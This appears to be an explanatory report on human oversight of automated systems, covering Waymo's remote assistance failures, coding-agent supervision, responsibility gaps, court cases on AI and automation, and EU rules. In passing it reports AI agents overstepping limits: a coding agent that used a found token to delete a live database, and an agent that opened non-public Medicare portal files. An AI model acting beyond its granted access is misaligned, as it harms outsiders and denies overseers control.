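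Much of the harm fell on people who had nothing to do with Waymo. According to SFCTA, its cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the city had trouble reporting blocked streets for the same reason that the streets were blocked. KQED notes that, from July 2026, a state law required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

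The published figures don't fully explain why the backlog became so large. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, 70 assistants could have handled them all in 50 minutes. Either the requests came in a short burst, or each answer took much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 assistants were free. The filing doesn't give the number of requests or the time each answer took.

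The order in which the cars were answered may also have mattered. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them could require answering a particular car first, whereas a queue that takes requests in order would spend time on cars that couldn't move. Smith was speculating that the queue was poorly managed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports instead that the cars lost their mobile connection, but Waymo's filing describes slow answers and doesn't mention lost connections.

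Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the failure was in Waymo's management of its operations, not in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Waymo took almost an hour to do so after requests surged, while the backlog in the hypothetical reaches half its final size in ten minutes. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals. Even if staff suspend service immediately after an alert, the cars already on the road will still need somewhere to go.

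### Fewer questions or more assistants

Waymo responded partly by reducing how often its cars request confirmation from remote staff. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to its current scale. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there proceed more decisively. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals.

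A good argument for this change is that, in a backlog, each question delays every car behind it in the queue, so a rule based only on the risk to the car asking will produce too many questions. Marking a region also replaces hundreds of hurried answers with one decision, and the person making it can check with the electricity company first.

But that decision applies at every dark signal in the region, including those where a four-way stop is the wrong rule. Waymo noted that police were directing traffic by hand at some intersections. The 7,000 successful crossings are reassuring, but an assistant may have confirmed some of them. It is hard to judge how useful the checks were without knowing how often assistants told a car not to go, and Waymo didn't include that figure in its accounts of the evening. If assistants nearly always told the car to go, the checks added delay and little protection.

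Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, would rather have more people available. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. In the same article, Koopman wants companies to prove they could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads, damage bridges and cut communications at once, and a setting for dark traffic signals would solve few of those problems. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that the company couldn't say how many people it had added.

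### What companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles about their remote assistants. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* summarises their replies. All seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per person. The assistants answer questions from the cars but don't monitor them, so this ratio is not a fan-out in the strict sense. If each answer takes 30 seconds, one person can handle 43 cars as long as each car sends a question no more than about once every 21 minutes. Without the actual request rate and answer time, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether 70 people are plenty or barely enough.

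The companies disclosed more about network delay, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the assistant.

| Company | Average delay in one direction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds to US centres, 250 to centres abroad | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not published |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back to the car | Not published |
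| Zoox | Not published | 333 milliseconds |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. No federal standard limits the delay, and Markey's office concludes that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research concerns people who steer remotely, whereas most of these assistants only advise the car. Tesla's assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, the car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

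When a stationary car waits for advice, the network causes very little of the delay. Messages to and from a Waymo assistant take about 0.3 seconds in total if she works in the United States and 0.5 seconds if she works abroad. If she needs 30 seconds to study the scene and answer, moving her job to the United States shortens the exchange by less than 1%. In the simulator studies, even drivers sitting in the car typically needed a few seconds to take over, and a remote assistant hasn't seen what led up to the question. When requests back up, the wait before she opens one can be longer than all the other delays combined.

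Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill with standards for network delay, assistants' qualifications and location, and reporting. A limit on network delay alone would not cover the time questions spend waiting in a queue, as they did on 20 December. A limit on the total time from question to answer would cover that wait, but it would also pressure assistants to answer before they understood the scene.

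### A wrong answer in Austin

A quick answer also doesn't help if it is wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

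The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, one directly behind the Waymo car, but nobody crashed.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or had received outdated images over a slow connection. Both are less likely because the assistant worked in Michigan. Waymo's assistants abroad need only a local licence, and its US centres have a shorter average delay than those abroad. The NTSB's account doesn't include what the assistant saw, how long the answer took, or how many other requests were waiting.

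Every company had assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case shows why that is hard to guarantee. A car can reject advice that contradicts clear sensor data, but it requests help when the data is unclear. In Austin, the human's answer overrode the car's safe default.

The two possible mistakes also differ in severity. If an assistant wrongly says that the signals are active, the car waits too long and annoys the drivers behind it, but if she wrongly says that they are off, the car may drive past children crossing the road. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car moves off in such cases, which would double the work for a small share of questions. This would help less if the first assistant's mistake came from a poor image, since the second would see the same image.

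If the 70 assistants in the hypothetical answered 99% of their 1,500 hourly requests correctly, they would still give 15 wrong answers an hour. Most would probably cause only delay, but the company has to make sure that the few questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous get more than 30 seconds of one person's attention.

Human error accounts for only part of the school-bus problem, and possibly a small part. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a defect in how the cars responded to school buses. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could set off again before it had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. All the affected cars had received the update by the time of the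 filing, so the incident on 12 January happened after the repair.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The article doesn't give the number of incidents that involved a remote assistant's answer. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause by September. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* said in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

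### Teams of software agents

An engineer who supervises several coding agents faces the same arithmetic, though waiting usually does less harm. An agent that has saved its work can often wait an hour for an answer, but one halfway through moving a live database may be keeping a website offline, so the engineer should answer its question first.

Suppose she runs 12 agents, each of which works for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of her time. Fan-out is exactly 12, which leaves her no time for anything else. Then a shared test server fails and all 12 agents ask for help at once. If she deals with them one by one, the last waits 55 minutes. If the software groups the requests by cause, she can tell all the agents together to wait for the server and spend five minutes instead of an hour.

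Grouping has the same weakness as marking a region as blacked out. If 11 agents failed because of the server and the twelfth failed because it had broken its own code, the shared answer hides the twelfth agent's mistake. The software should show her any differences between the grouped requests, and retest each agent's work once the server is running again.

She can also limit how much work is waiting for her. For example, she might prevent agents from starting new jobs while three finished ones await review. This is like suspending a robotaxi service before the streets fill up, and it will leave some agents idle. Without a limit, she will feel pressure to review faster as finished work piles up, in addition to the approval fatigue that many prompts can cause.

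She can't use the robotaxi cases to decide how many agents to run, because reviewing an hour of programming is very different from answering a question about a traffic light. The Microsoft study in which each participant supervised three browser tasks at once is closer to her work, but too small to establish a safe number. A company could test this by planting errors while engineers supervise two, four and then eight agents. If they catch far fewer errors with eight agents than with four, the limit should be nearer four, even if the fan-out formula gives 12.

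## Who answers for a decision made at machine speed

If one of the engineer's 12 agents deletes a customer's records after she clicks "allow", the log shows that she approved it. Whether she deserves the blame depends on what she could have known and done in the seconds before she clicked. Some of the blame may belong to whoever decided that one engineer should supervise 12 agents.

### What a person needs before blame is fair

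Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the facts surrounding it and can choose freely among alternatives. She can fairly answer for a decision if she knew what she was deciding or could have found out, had time to think, had the authority to refuse, and would not have suffered for refusing. Fast systems can remove all four conditions even if her job description stays the same.

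The person overseeing an agent lacks knowledge of what it did when it takes 60 steps in six minutes and she sees only its summary. She lacks time to judge its requests when prompts arrive faster than she can read them. She can also lose the authority to refuse when a prompt arrives too late. If the agent asks for approval after moving half of a live database, refusing may leave the website broken, so approving is her only practical option.

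The only penalty for refusing may be a missed quota. Suppose a reviewer has to clear 120 prompts an hour, or one every 30 seconds, and every refusal takes an extra five minutes because she has to write a reason and restart the job. Each refusal puts her ten prompts behind. Three in an hour leave her a quarter short of her quota, and a manager who sees only the totals will think she is slow.

A missing condition doesn't always excuse the person. A driver who looks at his phone, for example, has deprived himself of knowledge. But if the company's arrangements removed the condition, the company should take at least part of the blame.

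### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest operator.

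One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which early headlines blamed on human error. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading the operators relied on was wrong. Plant managers had also known for weeks about a troublesome filter and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

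The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a harder case. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning went silent at the most extreme angles and came back whenever a pilot began to correct the problem, which made the right action seem wrong. Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of this type, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

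Certification rules add to the problem. Elish describes how an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under such rules, if the handover causes an accident, only the pilot can have failed. A software company applies a similar standard if it considers its agent safe whenever the agent shows a prompt before acting.

Elish writes about public blame in the United States, not legal liability. Not every failure produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The press didn't report them until nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief said within days that Uber would probably not be at fault, and only the operator was ever convicted. The concept helps explain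 why operators get blamed, but it can't determine how much blame they deserve.

### Whether anyone is left to blame

Matthias worried about a different injustice, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. On his account, an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning while it works undermines this division. Suppose a lift system learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this. Matthias calls this problem the responsibility gap.

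He also says that speed can make supervision impossible. Nobody can check in real time the decisions of a computer that runs 16 lifts or a nuclear power plant. His argument about learning fits most current AI agents imperfectly because they don't retrain themselves as they work, but their developers still can't predict every action.

The argument depends on what a responsible person has to foresee. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts run well doesn't rule out a particular error. That seems too quick, because the manager of the hypothetical shop knows that about 20 of tomorrow's 1,000 refunds will be wrong, even though she can't say which. She can answer for accepting that rate and for setting the limit on losses without foreseeing any single mistake.

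Some critics deny that there is a gap, because the law can always hold an organisation responsible. A company chose to use the system, profits from it and can insure against its errors. Courts already make employers pay for their employees' negligence and manufacturers pay for defective products, often without finding an individual who deserves blame.

This is convincing about compensation but less so about blame, since serious criminal offences usually require someone who knew of the danger or ignored it, and a bereaved family can receive a company's payment without learning who made the decision. It can also be unclear which of the firms behind an agent should pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility after a failure. Compensation is probably enough for a wrong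 £40 refund, but after a death or the loss of a disability benefit, people may reasonably want an explanation from someone who could have prevented it.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. The conditions are meant to ensure that a person can answer for what a system does. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. A refund assistant that rejects every return on day 31, including one from a customer in hospital, fails this condition if the shop's managers would have made an exception.

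The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. A company with many experts can still fail this condition. Its programmers may know the system's limits but assume that the users will answer for it, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

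Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. Someone who chooses to drink before driving is responsible for a crash even if he is too drunk to avoid it. In the same way, a manager who approved payment limits last month can be responsible for a payment made within them in milliseconds. Clicking "allow" without understanding the action doesn't satisfy tracing. The conditions leave open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to those reasons, so two people could apply the conditions to the same system and disagree. Meeting the conditions also doesn't make a system good, because a commander could have full control of a weapon and knowingly use it for an unlawful attack.

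### Air Canada and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how easily a tribunal can hold a company responsible without examining any individual's conduct. The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot's wrong statement about bereavement fares as negligent misrepresentation. Jake Moffatt therefore had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue and the airline had made it negligently, and that reasonable reliance on it caused a loss.

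The tribunal called Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for its chatbot "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check one against the other, so the link did not make the customer responsible for checking the chatbot's answer.

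The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. It did not ask which employee had approved the chatbot or how fast the chatbot answered. Of the award, 650.88 Canadian dollars were damages and the rest was interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

The case has limited reach because it is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were simple, with one company, one screenshot and an easily calculated loss. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared company with a clear warning beside the chatbot might have done better.

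### A driver and a manufacturer in Florida

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide responsibility between a human supervisor and the company that relied on him. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

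Tesla blamed McGee, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the crash was the fault of a distracted driver and had nothing to do with Autopilot. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, Tesla maintained throughout that it had never intended Autopilot to replace human judgement and attention.

The plaintiffs answered that Tesla should have designed for drivers who stop paying attention. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main alleged defects: Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for, and its system for checking drivers' attention was inadequate. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers about what the system could do.

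In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled a separate case. The jury valued the harm at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages didn't depend on Tesla's share of the fault, and they made up more than four-fifths of what it was ordered to pay.

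The verdict treats the driver's carelessness and the company's reliance on his attention as separate faults. That is fairer than blaming only one of them, but its effect depends on who gets hurt. Marquette University Law School points out that if McGee had been the injured plaintiff, the rules in most states would have given him nothing, because he was mostly at fault. Its *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not to blame. If supervisors are usually the ones hurt by their own inattention, a manufacturer has less financial reason to design for it.

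The verdict may still be overturned. Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge to set it aside, arguing that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that the company had given extensive warnings. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed. In September the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the appeal court to vacate the verdict because of McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

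### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

McGee should have been watching and wasn't, whereas the American health insurer Cigna is accused of never giving its reviewers enough time to judge. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of treatments Cigna would pay for, and doctors rejected the mismatches in batches.

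At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months, so the saving depends almost entirely on doctors not reading the claims.

Cigna replied that the reports misrepresented the process. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool with no AI, which covered common, low-cost tests and treatments and helped pay doctors faster. It also said the reviews didn't prevent anyone from getting care, because they took place after treatment. But a patient whose claim Cigna rejects may still have to pay the bill.

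If doctors signed in batches, the 1.2 seconds doesn't measure how long anyone thought about a particular patient. The judgement, if there was any, came earlier, when someone decided which diagnoses justified which tests. Cigna could defend that as a rule made in advance and name the doctor who approved it. The rule is harder to defend if a patient's policy promises that a doctor will decide whether her treatment was medically necessary.

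Patients made that argument in a class action they filed in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if true, so the ruling didn't establish that Cigna's reviews were improper.

### Files on a Medicare portal

People can challenge a decision only if they find out about it. Moffatt had a screenshot and Cigna's patients had rejected claims. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September.

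Until then, the government had no reason to check what the agent had read, fix any weakness in the portal or warn anyone affected. Responsibility for the delay depends on when OpenAI's staff found out. If they knew in June, somebody chose to wait or failed to pass the information on. If they found out only in September, OpenAI was running an agent whose actions nobody had reviewed for about three months. If the portal's operator left files open to any visitor, it shares the blame for the access, but that doesn't excuse a developer whose agent goes where it has no permission to be.

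An approval prompt would not have informed the Australian government, because these prompts go to the agent's user or developer. Where an agent can affect outsiders, the accountable company should therefore also have a duty to tell them about a problem, with a deadline that starts when the company discovers it.

### European tests of whether a human role is real

Two European laws are meant to distinguish real human involvement from a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but under the first two the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

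Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a clerk who routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on it. The human review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

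In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown that they had any real influence on the outcome. The burden of proof mattered because the drivers could hardly have known what Uber's staff did.

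The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated people's credit scores automatically, and lenders used the scores to decide on loans. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having another firm's employee formally make the final decision.

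Article 14 of the EU's AI Act approaches the problem through design. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many that organisations use for hiring, credit and public benefits. Their providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
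- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover knowledge and authority fairly well. But they set no minimum time for a decision, and they don't expressly protect an overseer whose manager thinks she refuses too often. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time, but an organisation could also comply on paper while giving a well-trained reviewer more decisions than she has time to consider.

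These duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Until the duties apply, Article 22 is the more useful of the two for someone challenging a token review.

Both laws leave out much of what semi-autonomous systems do. An agent that deletes a company's database usually makes no decision about a person, and ordinary coding isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The company's responsibility then depends mostly on its contracts and the general law of negligence, as Air Canada's did.

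### Whether required oversight protects a bad system

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency that would struggle to defend an unreliable benefits algorithm can adopt it by promising that an official will check every result. When the algorithm fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

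Green argues that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the plan and reject it. The low detection rates in Anthropic's experiment support his doubts about oversight, but its testers were approving shell commands, and an official with a claimant's file may do better.

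The usual defence of imperfect oversight is that it gives affected people someone to appeal to. A claimant who missed an appointment because she was in hospital can explain this to an official, though not to an algorithm, and the official may make an exception. This defence is stronger for appeals than for routine approval. An official who approves 500 results a day sees only what the system shows her, while one who hears an appeal gets new facts from someone with a strong reason to find the mistake.

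Appeals help only people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to contest it. An agency could treat a low number of appeals as proof of accuracy even if most claimants had given up. Combining Green's proposal with a right of appeal would probably protect people better than requiring an official to click to approve every case. The agency would have to prove that the routine checks work, and the official hearing appeals would need the power to reverse the decision and correct the rule that produced it.

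### Records that separate judgement from a reflex

Response times help an investigator tell a considered approval from a reflex click, but the investigator needs the individual times, because an average can hide how a clerk divided their attention. Suppose two clerks each answer 100 prompts in an average of 20 seconds. One spends 20 seconds on every case, while the other spends ten seconds on each of 95 routine cases and three and a half minutes on each of the five difficult ones.

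Response times are also stronger evidence that someone did not exercise judgement than that they did. Nobody can read a 200-word summary in 1.2 seconds, but a clerk who leaves a prompt open for three minutes may have been away from her desk. An investigator would need to combine several records to reconstruct what she could have decided.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
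| The exact screen the reviewer saw, and the underlying data at that moment | Whether she could have known about the problem |
| When the prompt appeared, when she opened it and when she answered | How long she had, separate from how long the prompt waited |
| How many other prompts and systems she was handling | Whether her employer gave her enough time |
| Which files or details she opened before answering | Whether she checked anything beyond the summary |
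| Her reason, in her own words, for high-stakes decisions | Whether she considered the particulars of the case |
| Past refusals, and what happened to the job and to her afterwards | Whether she could refuse without being overruled or penalised |
| Who set the limits, quotas and staffing, and when | Who else should answer for the outcome |

An investigator can also show the saved screen, mixed in with harmless cases, to several experienced reviewers who don't know the outcome, and give them as long as the original reviewer had. If most of them miss the problem too, the fault probably lies in the display or the deadline, but if most of them catch it, it becomes fairer to ask whether she was careful enough.

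Written reasons are easy to fake. If every approval carries the same sentence, or the assistant drafts the explanation for the clerk to accept, the text is no better evidence than the click. Requiring a reason for every prompt would also use up the time the clerk needs for the decision, so an organisation should ask for reasons only where the stakes justify it. Staff would be right to distrust detailed records of screens and response times if the company uses them only against reviewers.

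Companies also have an incentive to keep too few records. According to Marquette University Law School, it was suggested at the Tesla trial that the company had deleted crash data. When Air Canada offered no figure for the bereavement fare, the Civil Resolution Tribunal inferred that the airline had no evidence against Moffatt's figure and accepted it. If courts treated missing review records the same way, a company that claimed a person had considered a decision, but kept no record of it, would have to answer for the decision as if nobody had.

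## How organisations set the limits of autonomy and move them

To set limits on an AI system, an organisation can start by listing the actions the system could take and grading each by the harm it could do. It then decides how people will supervise each action and names an owner. Finally, it writes down what evidence would justify more autonomy and what events would reduce it. It should do this before launch, because once the system is saving money, its managers will find it harder to accept a tighter limit.

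### Listing and grading the actions

The list should contain everything the system's permissions allow, which may be more than its designers intend. PocketOS's staff would never have listed "delete the live database" among their coding agent's tasks, but the agent found a token that allowed it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft for banks and their regulators, therefore compares written policy with the actual settings. If the policy specifies read-only access but the agent's credential lets it change data, the profile records the conflict. The draft also requires a list of prohibited actions. It warns that agents may be able to do together what none of them could do alone, for example when one retrieves account data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it.

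The organisation then grades each action by the worst loss it could cause, whether someone can undo it, how long it can wait, and who would bear the harm. A retailer might grade the actions of its refund assistant like this.

| Action | Worst loss | Can someone undo it? | Can it wait? | Who bears the harm | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | One customer's details reach a stranger | No | Seconds | The customer | Automatic; staff audit the records |
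| Pay a refund of up to $100 | $100, many times over if a fault repeats | Rarely | Minutes | The retailer | Automatic, with a daily cap; staff audit a sample |
| Pay a larger refund | The price of the item | Rarely | A day | The retailer | A clerk approves each one |
| Refuse a refund | The price of the item | Yes, by paying later | A day | The customer | A clerk decides |
| Change a customer's bank details | Every later payment to that customer | Rarely | A day | The customer | The assistant has no permission |

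An action's deadline determines how it can be supervised. If the action can't wait for a person to review it and the worst loss it could cause is unacceptable, the retailer has to forbid it or make it smaller.

Each row also needs an owner with the authority to tighten the limit without asking anyone else. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has senior leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams build and monitor the agent, security teams set the basic protections, and users report problems. The finance draft requires a named owner to sign the profile. A retailer could divide the work this way and also have a named owner sign, as long as the owner's bonus doesn't depend on how many refunds the assistant pays without review.

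### Refunds at $1.20 a review

Suppose a review takes three minutes of a clerk's time at $24 an hour, so it costs the retailer $1.20. The table compares this cost with the losses that reviews could prevent each month.

| | Small refunds | Large refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds a month | 10,000 | 500 |
| Wrong refunds (2%) | 200 | 10 |
| Average loss from each | $30 | $400 |
| Total loss without review | $6,000 | $4,000 |
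| Cost of reviewing every refund | $12,000 | $600 |

Reviewing the small refunds would cost twice as much as it could save, even if the clerks caught every error. Reviewing the large ones costs $600 for every $4,000 of errors, so it saves money if the clerks catch more than 15% of the errors.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Clerks who caught the same share of wrong refunds would prevent $544 of losses at a cost of $600. The retailer can plant wrong refunds among the real ones to measure how many its own clerks catch. If they catch 60%, they prevent $2,400 of losses and the retailer gains $1,800 a month after the $600 cost.

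The dividing line between small and large refunds should also depend on the share of errors that clerks catch. If 2% of refunds are wrong, spending $1.20 on a review is worthwhile for refunds above $100 when clerks catch 60% of errors, and above $200 when they catch 30%. This assumes that the organisation loses the full value of a wrong refund and that errors are equally common at every refund size.

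### What the sum leaves out

Clerks also refuse some refunds they should pay. If they refuse 2% of the 490 correct large refunds, about ten honest customers a month are denied their money. Suppose each of them stops shopping there, and the retailer loses $200 in future profit per customer. That loss of almost $2,000, together with the $600 cost of review, cancels out the $2,400 saved by clerks who catch 60% of errors. The customers also lose about $3,900 in refunds they were owed, which never appears in the retailer's accounts. The retailer would do better to have clerks ask for a photo or a receipt before refusing a refund.

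The assistant's own wrong refusals are even easier to overlook because they save the retailer money, so the retailer has a clerk review every refusal, although it lets the assistant pay small refunds alone. If the assistant proposes 500 refusals a month, reviewing them costs another $600.

The error rate may also change once people learn the rule. A thief who discovers that the assistant pays up to $100 without review can claim $95 and do the same the next day. If the share of wrong small refunds rises from 2% to 6%, with the same average loss, the retailer loses $18,000 a month. Reviewing every small refund for $12,000 a month would then be worthwhile if clerks caught more than two-thirds of the errors.

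An audit can detect such a rise at much lower cost. If staff check 300 random small refunds a month, they should find about six wrong ones at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If the retailer brings back full review whenever the sample contains 13 or more, it would have about a 90% chance of catching the rise in the first full month, and would bring back review unnecessarily less than once in 100 months. Even if each audit takes 15 minutes, the sample costs $1,800. The audits need to be thorough, because these figures assume that staff recognise every wrong refund they check.

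### An IT department with three tiers

IMDA gives a real example of grading from Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells automation software. Dayos scored every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, with the requester's confirmation; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
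| 30% | Corrections to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Changes to live systems, security and permissions | People only |

Dayos says it may give the agent some of the requests in the last group once better safeguards have worked in real use. It reports that the agent saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Its account shows how a company can grade requests, but it gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell whether Dayos graded them well.

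The password resets are the most doubtful case. Dayos counts them as fully reversible, but if the agent gives an impostor access, a second reset can't take back whatever the impostor has read. The requester's confirmation doesn't protect against this either, because the requester is the impostor. A company should therefore grade an action by what it makes possible as well as by what it changes directly.

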